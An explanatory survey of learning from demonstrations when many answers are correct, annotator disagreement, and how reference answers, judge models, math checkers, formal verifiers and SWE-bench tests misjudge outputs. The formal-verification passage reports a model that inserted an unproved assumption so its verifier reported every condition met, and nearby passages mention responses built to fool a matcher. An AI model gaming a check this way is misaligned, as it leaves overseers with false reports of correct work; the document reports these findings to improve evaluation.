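The result also depends on a demonstrator who systematically avoids one answer. If 1 was always correct and the demonstrator chose evenly at random between the two correct answers, ten demonstrations would leave out 1 only about once in a thousand times. Real demonstrators fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, programmers at a company with a strict style guide might never write a loop in one of the ways the language allows, and a learner that saw only their code couldn't tell whether the missing version was wrong or just not the company's style.

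### When demonstrations are enough

Hanneke and colleagues find an exact condition for when demonstrations suffice. An overlap rule combines at most ℓ + 1 rules from the list and accepts only the answers they all accept. It applies only to inputs where such an answer exists. A learner can succeed from demonstrations if and only if it could learn all of these overlap rules from examples that list every correct answer.

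The condition is necessary because a demonstrator may show only answers that several rules have in common. The data then don't distinguish those rules, so the learner has to do well whichever of them is true. If its error is at most 1% under each of three rules, its answers fall outside their overlap at most 3% of the time, which means it has in effect learned the overlap rule.

In the example with three answers, a rule that always accepts 1 and the rule that never does share only one accepted answer for each input. That answer is 2 for some inputs and 3 for others, in no particular pattern. Even a learner shown the shared answer for a thousand inputs would have to guess it for the next one, so the class isn't learnable from demonstrations.

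If each rule accepts at most ℓ answers per input, overlaps of more than ℓ + 1 rules don't need to be checked separately. When several rules have no answer in common for some input, we can take one of them and, for each answer it accepts, add another that rejects that answer. This gives at most ℓ + 1 rules with no answer in common. Three rules can be necessary when ℓ = 2. For example, any two of the correct sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} share an answer, but no answer is in all three.

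The proof that the condition is sufficient uses a learner that resembles the voting methods. It keeps many candidate rules and looks for answers that have a small error under all of them. It can't identify the true rule, so its success depends on how rarely the candidates conflict. A conflict occurs when ℓ + 1 of them have no answer in common.

### How many demonstrations it takes

Even when the condition holds, learning from demonstrations can take many more examples than learning from full correct sets. A learner shown full correct sets needs about twice as many examples to halve its error. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for the worst lists of rules, a learner shown demonstrations needs about 2^ℓ times as many, where ℓ is the number of correct answers per input. That is 4 times as many with two correct answers, 8 with three and 1,024 with ten.

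The reason is easiest to see in an example with ℓ = 2. The inputs are the cells of an n × n grid, and the possible answers are 1 and 2. Each cell has a base answer, chosen by a coin toss, which is always correct. The other answer is also correct, unless it is 1 and the cell is in one hidden column, or it is 2 and the cell is in one hidden row. The demonstrator always shows the base answer, so the demonstrations contain no information about where the hidden column and row are.

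If the learner answers 1 for a cell it hasn't seen, it is wrong when the cell is in the hidden column (probability 1/n) and the cell's base answer is 2 (probability 1/2). The error is therefore 1/(2n), and it is the same if the learner answers 2. The learner can do better only on cells it has already seen. Going from a 10 by 10 grid to a 20 by 20 grid halves the error on unseen cells, from 5% to 2.5%, but quadruples the number of cells to demonstrate, from 100 to 400.

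If each example showed the full set of correct answers, the learner would need a number of examples proportional to n rather than n². A cell whose only correct answer is 2 would reveal the hidden column, and about one cell in 2n is of this kind. With ℓ possible answers, the grid has ℓ dimensions and n^ℓ cells, which produces the factor of 2^ℓ.

The same power appears in the analysis of their learner. Suppose that, for some input, every answer is rejected by at least a share ν of the candidate rules. If ℓ + 1 candidates are drawn at random, the first accepts at most ℓ answers. Each of those answers can be matched with a different one of the other ℓ candidates, which rejects it with probability at least ν. The candidates therefore conflict, meaning that they have no accepted answer in common, with probability at least ν^ℓ. Because this bound can be much smaller than ν, the learner can still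 have a noticeable error when candidates almost never conflict. With ℓ = 2, an error of 10% can occur with conflicts on only 1% of inputs. Reducing the error to 5% means reducing conflicts to 0.25%. This takes about four times as many demonstrations, since conflicts become rarer roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

These results concern the worst lists of rules and the least helpful demonstrators. Hanneke and colleagues note that other lists, equally complex by their measure, need only about twice as many demonstrations to halve the error. The constants in the lower bound are also small. For the simplest case with two correct answers and an error of 0.1%, it guarantees only that the learner needs more than 27 demonstrations. The bound describes how the number of demonstrations grows, so it is a poor estimate of the number itself. A one-sentence summary has hundreds of correct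 versions, and multiplying the demonstrations needed by 2 to the power of several hundred would make the task hopeless. Models do learn to summarise from demonstrations, so the rules for a good summary can't be much like the hidden rows and columns of the grid.

Verdicts would also be less useful in some applications than the theory suggests. Hanneke and colleagues show that when the number of possible answers is finite, the same lists of rules are learnable from verdicts as from full sets. But their learner proposes answers at random during training, and their bound for it grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. Random guessing works with three possible answers, but almost no random string of words is an acceptable summary, so a learner that writes text must already be able to propose plausible answers before verdicts become informative.

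According to the paper, its authors proved the results for full sets and verdicts with finitely many answers, and developed the other results, including those on demonstrations, with help from the language models Claude and ChatGPT. Readers can check the examples above by hand, but the full proofs run to many pages.

### When some demonstrations are wrong

So far every demonstration has been correct. If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, setting a rule's weight to zero after it rejects one demonstration might eliminate the true rule. Joshi and colleagues therefore give a gentler version of their algorithm. In one setting, it halves the weight of any rule that rejects the demonstration and increases by half the weight of any rule that rejects the learner's answer. The goal is also weaker, because the learner only has to come within ε of the demonstrator's accuracy.

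The learner improves more slowly when the demonstrator may be wrong. With correct demonstrations, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, so halving ε doubles it. If the demonstrator may be wrong any fraction of the time, the bound on that number grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it.

Hanneke and colleagues show that even correct demonstrations can mislead a learner if the correct set varies from one occasion to the next, and that this can happen with only one input. Suppose the correct set is {1, 2} two thirds of the time and {3} the rest of the time. A demonstrator who picks evenly from the correct set shows 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The best answers are 1 and 2, which are each wrong a third of the time, while 3 is wrong two thirds of the time. But the three answers would also appear equally often if the sets were {1, 3} and {2}, where 2 is the worst answer, or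 {2, 3} and {1}, where 1 is the worst. A learner that picks evenly among the three answers is wrong 4/9 of the time, compared with 1/3 for the best answer. Any other strategy does worse in at least one of the three cases, and more demonstrations don't help.

### Several attempts at each question

A learner has an easier task if it may give several answers to each question. Programmers often evaluate code models this way, counting a problem as solved if any of k programs passes the tests. Joshi and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case. It picks the k answers one at a time, each time choosing the answer that satisfies the greatest total weight of rules not satisfied by earlier answers. If all the demonstrations are correct, all k answers are wrong on at most log base (k + 1) of |R| questions. For 1,024 rules, that is 10 questions with one answer each, 5 with three and 2 with thirty-one.

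*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that a second attempt helps more when the demonstrator is unreliable. With one attempt, growth proportional to 1/ε² is unavoidable in general. With two or more, the growth is proportional to 1/ε, however bad the demonstrator is.

They explain the improvement with a single question that has two possible answers, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% if ε is 1%. A learner with one attempt has to reach 51%, so it must work out which answer the demonstrator gives more often. After 625 demonstrations, there is still about a 16% chance that the wrong answer is ahead. As ε shrinks, the number of demonstrations needed grows with 1/ε². A learner with two attempts needs no demonstrations, because it can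 give both answers and always be right.

Most questions have more possible answers than a learner has attempts, so the learner still has to find out which answers are worth including. Chakraborty and Ma do this with another set of weights. For rules that either accept or reject an answer, their algorithm multiplies a rule's weight by 1 + k/4 if the rule accepts the demonstration but none of the learner's k answers. It multiplies the weight by 3/4 if the rule accepts at least one of the learner's answers but not the demonstration. No rule's weight drops to zero, so a wrong demonstration can't eliminate the true rule.

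To come within ε of the demonstrator's accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ, this learner needs at most about

(3 log|R| / log k + 3 log(1/δ) + 1) / ε

demonstrations, with natural logarithms. For 1,024 rules, an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, that is about 4,000 with two attempts and 1,600 with thirty-two. The same formula holds whether the demonstrator is right always or hardly ever, although matching a demonstrator who is hardly ever right is not much of an achievement.

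The further gain from thirty-two attempts isn't always available. The formula applies to one true rule, fixed before training. Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter test, in which the same trained learner must do as well as the demonstrator under every rule on the list. This makes sense if several rules are plausible accounts of what users want. The number of demonstrations needed still grows in proportion to 1/ε under this test. But when ε is small compared with 1/k, that number is no longer divided by log k, so attempts beyond the second don't reduce its order.

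The comparison favours the learner because it sets the best of k answers against a single answer from the demonstrator. To benefit, a user needs a way to recognise the best answer, such as a test suite for a program or a proof verifier for a formal proof. For the question with answers a and b, a user who received both and chose one by coin toss would be right 50% of the time, which is worse than the demonstrator's 52%. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much of the advantage would remain if the checker made mistakes.

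## When annotators disagree, is one of them wrong?

The guarantees for learning from demonstrations mostly assume that each input has a fixed set of correct answers, even if the learner never sees all of them. In practice, the usual way to find out which answers are acceptable is to ask several people, called annotators or raters. They often disagree, even when they only have to pick a label from a short list.

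### Four reasons for disagreement

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking raters whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory toward a person or group. Suppose three raters answer No and two answer Yes.

The two who clicked Yes may have been careless and not read the sentence properly. Or the guidelines may not specify how mild an insult can be and still count as derogatory, so raters will set different thresholds. The sentence is also ambiguous. An American may know "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War. Finally, two raters may understand the word the same way, apply the same definition of derogatory, and still disagree about whether a joke at a friend's expense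 demeans him.

A majority vote records No in all four cases and discards the two Yes answers as errors. This works well when the errors come from carelessness. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time and their slips are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. When the guidelines are unclear, though, the vote selects the most popular reading, which may not be what the guidelines' writer meant. When a word is ambiguous, the result depends on whom the evaluator recruited, and most of a Dutch panel might have answered Yes.

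When annotators disagree because of a real difference of judgement, a vote shows at best which view is more common, and a small panel is unreliable even for that. If 55% of the population would say No and 45% would say Yes, a majority of five randomly chosen people will say Yes about 41% of the time.

### Noise or information?

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, divides researchers into two camps. The first treats disagreement as noise and tries to remove it by voting, combining the labels statistically, or deleting items with low agreement. The second, which includes Plank, keeps the individual labels and uses them in training and testing. She prefers the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all hold, and she reserves "error" for differences caused by things like lapses of attention.

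The first camp has a good case when a question has a definite answer. Plank accepts that a vote makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" Deleting contested items is harder to defend. She cites research finding that training only on high-agreement items could make a model worse. A test without contested items is also easier than the work the model will do.

If carelessness caused most disagreement, asking many well-screened people should produce a large majority for one answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from existing tests. About two thirds of the items came from two tests of natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect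 or neither.

The team screened annotators with check items on which more than 95% of an earlier group of 50 people had chosen the same label. They couldn't screen by how often annotators agreed with each other, because disagreement was what they wanted to measure. For the inference tests, about 40% of applicants failed the entry test. For those who passed, roughly one item in ten was a check, and the team blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%.

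Some items remained evenly split. One context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators called it definitely correct and fifty chose neither. On another item, the official answer was probably wrong. The context describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators called this definitely correct, so it became the official answer. But 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neither, presumably because she could be listening to a podcast or to nothing.

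The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the items from one inference test and 32% of those from the other. These figures are high because Nie and colleagues picked only items on which the original annotators split three to two. The changed items make up about 4% and 5% of the full tests, though they didn't relabel the rest. Language models of the time were almost perfect on items with high agreement and barely better than chance on those with low agreement. Nie and colleagues therefore question whether a higher score on the contested items would mean a model had improved.

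An even split in ChaosNLI is ambiguous because every annotator had to choose one label, and the instructions were to choose the best one when uncertain. The parachute item may have divided people into two firm camps, or most of them might have accepted either label.

### Predicting what each person will say

The Learning with Disagreements competitions test how well systems predict the variation in annotators' labels. The 2023 edition covered only subjective tasks, and *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls training on combined labels "obviously inappropriate" for such tasks. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which used four datasets. Annotators rated from 1 to 6 how sarcastic a reply was, marked online replies in nine languages as ironic or not, rated from −5 to 5 how close two questions were to being paraphrases, and labelled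 natural language inference items, with more than one label allowed.

Systems could attempt two tasks, predicting the distribution of labels for an item and predicting which label each annotator gave. In one sarcasm item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated it 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the target distribution is 50% on 1, 25% on 2 and 25% on 3. The organisers scored rating scales with the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each piece of misplaced probability by the number of points it would have to move and adds up the results. A system that put all its probability on 1 would be off by 0.75, and one that put it all on 6 would be off by 4.25. Irony labels have no order, so their score was the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual probabilities. If people split 60–40 and a system predicts 100–0, the distance is 0.8. The organisers also adapted this measure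 for the inference items.

For the second task, the score on the irony and inference datasets was the error rate. On the other two datasets, it was the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale. The table compares the best system on each dataset with a baseline that gives every item the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower numbers are better, and the distances in different rows aren't comparable.

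| Dataset | Distribution, best system | Distribution, baseline | Individuals, best system | Individuals, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Fifteen teams took part. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model that received as many earlier labels as possible from the annotator whose answer it had to predict. Those labels greatly improved its predictions, while the annotator's age, gender and similar details made almost no difference, though one team with a smaller model benefited from knowing nationality and ethnicity. The three highest-ranked systems all predicted individual annotators' answers first, then built the distribution from those predictions.

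On irony, even the winning system got individual answers wrong 28.9% of the time, only slightly better than the baseline's 31.6%. The gains were much larger for paraphrase and inference, where the same four people labelled every item and explained their choices, and the leading systems used those explanations as input. An explanation often makes the chosen label obvious, so if systems also had explanations for the test items, they could partly infer the labels from them. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well any system would predict a new annotator's answers.

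The distribution is also a questionable target. If 70% of people would choose one label and 30% another, four annotators will all agree about a quarter of the time, making the item look uncontested. Guerdan and colleagues point out that training a model to match the distribution assumes that the raters resemble the eventual users and that their ratings contain no errors. A model that matched the distribution perfectly would reproduce careless clicks as often as annotators make them.

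### An interval instead of an accuracy

For a model that has to give a single label, Guerdan and colleagues propose checking whether the label is acceptable. They define a valid response set as all the responses that are correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of the task. This is the correct set of a labelling item. They then distinguish two measures:

score against majority labels = P(model's label = majority label)

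score against correct sets = P(model's label ∈ correct set)

Suppose a test has 100 items to be labeled Yes or No. Sixty items have one acceptable label, and on the other 40 both are acceptable. Model A always gives an acceptable label, but on 20 of the 40 it gives the label that is less common among annotators. Model B always gives the more common label on the 40 but mislabels 15 of the 60 clear items.

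| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 60 clear items | 60 | 45 |
| Matches the majority on the other 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Acceptable on the other 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Score against majority labels | 80% | 85% |
| Score against correct sets | 100% | 85% |

An evaluator who used majority labels would choose model B, although it is the only one that makes mistakes.

Scoring a model against majority labels can't overstate how often its answers are acceptable, as long as every majority label is itself acceptable. The original label for the woman with headphones probably wasn't acceptable, and a model that gave it would have earned an undeserved point. Guerdan and colleagues use randomly generated data to show that such scores can be too low, and that the error grows with the share of items that have several acceptable labels. The experiment illustrates the direction of the error but doesn't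 measure its size in any existing test.

Finding the correct set for every item takes a lot of work, so they suggest reporting each model's score as an interval. The simpler version needs only an estimate of how many items have several acceptable labels, which an evaluator can get by examining a random sample. Suppose she knows that 40 of the 100 items accept both labels, but not which 40. Model A missed the majority label 20 times. Anywhere from none to all of these misses could be on items that accept both labels, so its true score is between 80% and 100%. Model B's is between 85% and 100%. The intervals overlap, so she can't tell which model is better.

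The second version requires knowing which items accept several labels. There are 40 such items, and all of model A's misses fall on them, so the scores are exactly 100% for model A and 85% for model B. With three or more possible labels, some uncertainty would remain, because a label that differs from the majority's could still be unacceptable.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest identifying these items with little effort by sorting the test items by how much raters agree and choosing a cut-off. This can produce both false positives and false negatives. The original annotators split three to two over the headphones, although only one label seems defensible, and five Americans might all agree that "Cheesehead" is harmless. The method also applies only to questions with a fixed list of answers, so it can't score a summary.

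### Choosing a judge model

Evaluators face the same difficulty when they choose a judge model. They usually compare each candidate's ratings with human ratings and pick the one that agrees most. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. Suppose a person and a judge model would both accept either Yes or No as an answer to whether a summary is fluent. If each has to give one answer, and the person picks Yes while the model picks No, they seem to disagree although they accept the same answers. A second model that would accept only Yes matches the person's answer, so evaluators would pick it instead.

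The team used 11 rating tasks covering qualities such as fluency, relevance and toxicity. Commercial models rated each item ten times by choosing one answer and ten times by selecting every answer they found reasonable. The models differed widely in how likely they were to also accept an answer they hadn't chosen. On fluency, when a model had chosen the unfavourable answer, the estimated probability that it would also accept the favourable one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

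The team then picked the best judge by each of several measures of agreement and calculated how well it would decide which outputs to block and estimate how many outputs have some property. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the published version of the work, covers nine models and reports that the usual method sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected by comparing full sets of reasonable answers. In an example from the earlier version, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest as a judge of fluency by one measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many outputs were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the inference tasks, the usual method picked the right judge.

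The human side of this comparison is partly hypothetical because the existing datasets recorded only one answer per rater. The team assumed various probabilities that a person would also have accepted the other answer, within the range they had measured in models, and kept the probability the same for every item in a task. Under those assumptions, asking for both kinds of rating on 100 items worked almost as well as having each rater's full set of acceptable answers for every item. The recommendation that depends least on the simulation is to add a "Maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both Yes and No are reasonable.

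### Would accepting more labels excuse mistakes?

If evaluators accepted every label any annotator gave, a test would become easier as more people labelled it. ChaosNLI's annotators levelled off at an average accuracy of about 92% on check items. If their slips are independent, five such annotators will give at least one wrong label on about 34% of clear items, and a hundred will do so on nearly all of them. Requiring a minimum share of votes removes most slips, but it can also remove a correct minority reading. For example, one Dutch rater among a hundred Americans has only a 1% share of the votes, which is lower than the rate of careless errors.

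The definition of a valid response set avoids this problem in principle, because it includes only labels that are correct under a reasonable interpretation. But someone still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and Plank notes that the field lacks a good theory of what separates an error from a hard case.

Asking each annotator for all acceptable labels gives better evidence than counting first choices. If most annotators ticked both labels for the parachute item, both would belong in the correct set, and a label that only two in a hundred ticked would probably be a slip. This method takes annotators more effort. They may also overlook an option they would have endorsed on reflection, which Guerdan and colleagues allow for. Nor can the method supply missing knowledge, since an American who has never heard of the Dutch slur has no reason to tick Yes.

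Asking annotators for their reasons can supply that knowledge. The inference dataset in the 2025 competition, VariErr NLI, came from a project designed to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each label was valid given its explanation, which produced 7,732 judgements. Someone who explained that people wear headphones to listen to music would have shown that they had overlooked the word "definitely". The method takes a lot of work, with more than 15 judgements per item as well as the written explanations, and annotators may approve a weak label because its explanation is well phrased. The competition used only the labels and explanations from the first round, so systems could earn credit for predicting labels that the annotators later rejected.

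The remaining option is adjudication, in which another person, often an expert, reviews the contested items. If the adjudicator has to pick one label, this loses the same information as a vote. It is more useful to ask which labels are defensible and why the annotators differed. The adjudicator can then discard a careless label, rewrite an unclear guideline and send the item back, or keep both labels for an ambiguous sentence. When annotators understand a comment in the same way but differ over whether it is derogatory, the adjudicator can only add one more opinion. A website that has to keep or delete the comment still needs a single answer, but that label records the website's policy and doesn't show that annotators who chose differently made a mistake.

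## How do reference answers and tests misjudge correct outputs?

When the answer is a label from a short list, evaluators can write down every answer that might be acceptable. For translations, proofs and programs, they keep one or a few reference answers or write a checker, and software decides which outputs to accept. These methods range from strict to loose, and nearly all of them reject some correct outputs and accept some wrong ones.

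### Comparing words

Exact match gives an output 1 point if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 if it isn't. This works for sums like 457 plus 3, but Columbia's *Lec 4*, the notes for a course on language processing, explains two drawbacks for translation. A weak system scores 0 on almost every sentence, so its developers can't see small improvements, and a good system scores 0 whenever its wording differs from the reference. For example, "There was no laundry room" scores 0 if the reference is "It didn't have a laundry facility".

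Word-overlap measures give partial credit. BLEU calculates what share of the output's words appear in the reference, does the same for spans of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, a family of measures often used to evaluate summaries, mainly calculates what share of the reference's words or spans appear in the output.

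Suppose the reference is "Mill Bridge will close for eight months while the council repairs its cracked supports." The table compares a correct summary with a false one, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Output | Words in the reference | Two-word spans in the reference | BLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council has voted to shut Mill Bridge for eight months of repairs. | 8 of 13 | 4 of 12 | 0 |
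| Mill Bridge will open for eight months while the council repairs its cracked supports. | 13 of 14 | 11 of 13 | 78 |

The correct summary scores zero because it shares no four-word span with the reference. Evaluators normally add up the counts over a whole test set, which avoids such zeros, but the false sentence would still contribute more to the total. ROUGE on single words also scores the false sentence higher, at 93% compared with 57%.

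In Hashimoto's example, the question is whether someone enjoys the lectures and the reference answer is "Heck yes!" An overlap measure gives "Yup." a score of 0 and "Heck no!" a score of 0.67. He adds that these measures get worse as tasks become more open-ended, from translation to summaries, conversation and stories. They were still very useful in developing translation systems, because they take seconds to compute and can show progress long before a system produces a perfect sentence.

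Evaluators can also collect several references and credit an output for matching any of them. This helps when few outputs are correct. If there are 20 equally common correct phrasings, exact match against four different references accepts only 20% of correct outputs. Extra references can raise a score but never lower it, so adding "Yup." to the list raises that reply's score but leaves "Heck no!" at 0.67.

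### From accuracy to score

The effect of such errors on a system's score follows from three numbers. Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are correct, s the share of correct outputs that the scorer accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Accepted correct outputs make up ps of the total. The other 1 − p of the outputs are wrong, and accepted wrong outputs make up (1 − p)f. The system's score is therefore

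score = ps + (1 − p)f

If a system is right 80% of the time, and the scorer accepts 70% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57.

The same formula can be written as f + (s − f)p. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this form in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of checker errors, to describe the rewards that models receive in training. The scorer multiplies real differences between systems by s − f, which is 0.65 here, so an improvement of 10 points appears as 6.5. Even a perfect system scores only 70%. If s and f are the same for every system, and s is larger than f, the scorer still ranks them correctly.

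The ranking can change when s differs between systems. In the next table, system B is less accurate but writes in the style of the references, perhaps because its training data came from the same source.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Correct outputs accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 5% | 5% |
| Score | 57% | 64.5% |

System B scores higher than A as soon as the scorer accepts more than about 79% of its correct outputs.

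A score can also equal the true accuracy by coincidence. If p is 0.75, s is 0.9 and f is 0.3, the scorer wrongly rejects 7.5% of all outputs and wrongly accepts another 7.5%. The errors cancel, so the score is 75% even though 15% of the verdicts are wrong.

### Matching by meaning

A judge model can decide whether an output means the same as the reference, even if the wording differs. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this method, called answer matching, with the more common solution, multiple choice. Multiple choice makes grading exact, but it changes the task, because a model only has to tell the right option from the wrong ones.

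Multiple-choice options can reveal the right answer even without the question. A small model trained to pick the right option without seeing the question scored 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test where most questions have ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. These results don't show that ordinary models take such shortcuts. Without this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

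The team then had a model answer competition mathematics problems and measured how closely several scoring methods agreed with a program that checks the final answer. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Scoring method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
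| Small Qwen3 model as judge, with the reference answer | 0.97 |

About 85% of the errors under multiple choice were cases where the model got credit for a problem it got wrong when it had to produce the answer itself. On questions with ordinary-language answers, several judge models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. The choice of method also changed how models ranked on the same questions.

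Chandak and colleagues tested answer matching only on questions with one correct answer, apart from differences in wording. When a question has several distinct correct answers, even a perfect matcher rejects those that aren't in the key. For some questions, checking the output directly is easier than matching it to a reference. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can quickly check for a loop, but deciding whether two large networks are the same can be extremely slow. The team also didn't test responses written to fool the matcher, such as one that lists several answers to raise the chance of a match.

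### Checking answers in mathematics

Most mathematics tests ask for a single final answer, but that answer can be written in many ways. One problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, and its reference answer is 448/15625. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker rejected the equal value 0.028672. Over 500 problems, this checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

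*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found the same pattern in three widely used checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers. Such programs have trouble recognizing that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equivalent, or 0.5π and 90°. One checker also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from strong reasoning models, 92% on average, than from weaker models. So s can fall as systems improve, and the score then understates the better system's lead.

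A checker's settings also affect whether it accepts a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One checker also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38.5% of about 226,000 responses rejected by a checker were correct. The checker most often rejected these because they differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. A response counted as correct only if two judge models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. However, 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that were rejected, which can be lower. In the earlier example with a score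 of 57%, the scorer rejects 30% of correct outputs, but these make up 56% of its rejections.

Judge models recognise more equivalent forms, but they can be too lenient. On the 500 problems that included the treasure islands, a judge model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a response that had miscopied the problem. It did far worse than the matchers that Chandak and colleagues tested, perhaps partly because the responses came from a model without training as an assistant and some were malformed. Gupta and Joshi also cite work in which judge models approved a response consisting only of a colon.

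Huang and colleagues combine the two methods by running a rule-based checker first and having a judge model reconsider only the answers the checker rejected. In their tests, this increased the share of correct answers that were accepted by about 3 percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

### Checking proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, but a program can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The program checks that every step follows from the previous ones, so it accepts any valid proof. Among the methods discussed here, formal verification therefore works best when many answers are correct.

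The program verifies only the formal statement, and a person or a model has to translate the original problem into that statement. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five collections of formal problems. The audit listed 4,833 findings, and the auditors proved 398 of them mechanically. Some statements were trivially true, so an empty argument could pass, while others were impossible to prove, so a system that interpreted the original problem correctly would fail.

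Formal checks of software have similar gaps. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. When no program could meet one specification, the model added an unproved assumption, and the verifier reported that every condition was satisfied. The researchers therefore run a separate audit that rejects submissions that change the specification or assume what they should prove.

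Most written proofs are in ordinary language, so evaluators use judge models to assess them. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a judge that rejected a valid proof for building a standard family of sets from closed intervals rather than open ones, although both give the same family. Making judges stricter creates more such errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a system that examines each step separately. The system found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs but accepted only eight of eleven valid ones, so f is zero and s is 73%. Both figures are rough because the test used only 21 proofs.

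*ComBench* (2026) includes combinatorics problems that ask for an arrangement with certain properties instead of an argument. A program tests whether a submitted arrangement has those properties, so it can accept correct answers that nobody anticipated. A language model compares the program with the original problem, because a mistake in the program would change the task.

### Tests that reject correct programs

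Test suites play the same role for software. A suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones, so it can accept programs written very differently from the developer's. But many suites also check details that only the developer's version has.

SWE-bench, a widely used software engineering benchmark, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault or missing feature, along with the code from before the developers fixed it. It writes a patch (a set of code changes) without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix, and others check that existing functions still work. The original developers wrote these tests to check their own patch and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

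In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. A second audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8% they tested functions that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

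One problem asks for type hints to be shown in the diagrams that pyreverse draws of Python code. Type hints are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a patch that displays the type hints correctly can still fail because its author chose another name. In another problem, the developers had fixed three faults in one function at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

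The figure of 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the whole test, and some of the unaudited problems may also be faulty. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description, a perfect engineer would score at most 83.6%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%. The research organisation Epoch AI separately estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid. It noted that the figure depends on how much an evaluator expects a programmer to infer from a project's conventions.

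A model can sometimes pass a faulty problem because it has memorized the original patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` setting that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. Such memorization raises s in the formula, because it makes the model more likely to write a patch that the tests accept, out of the possible correct ones. Two equally skilled models can then get different scores because one was trained on more of the projects.

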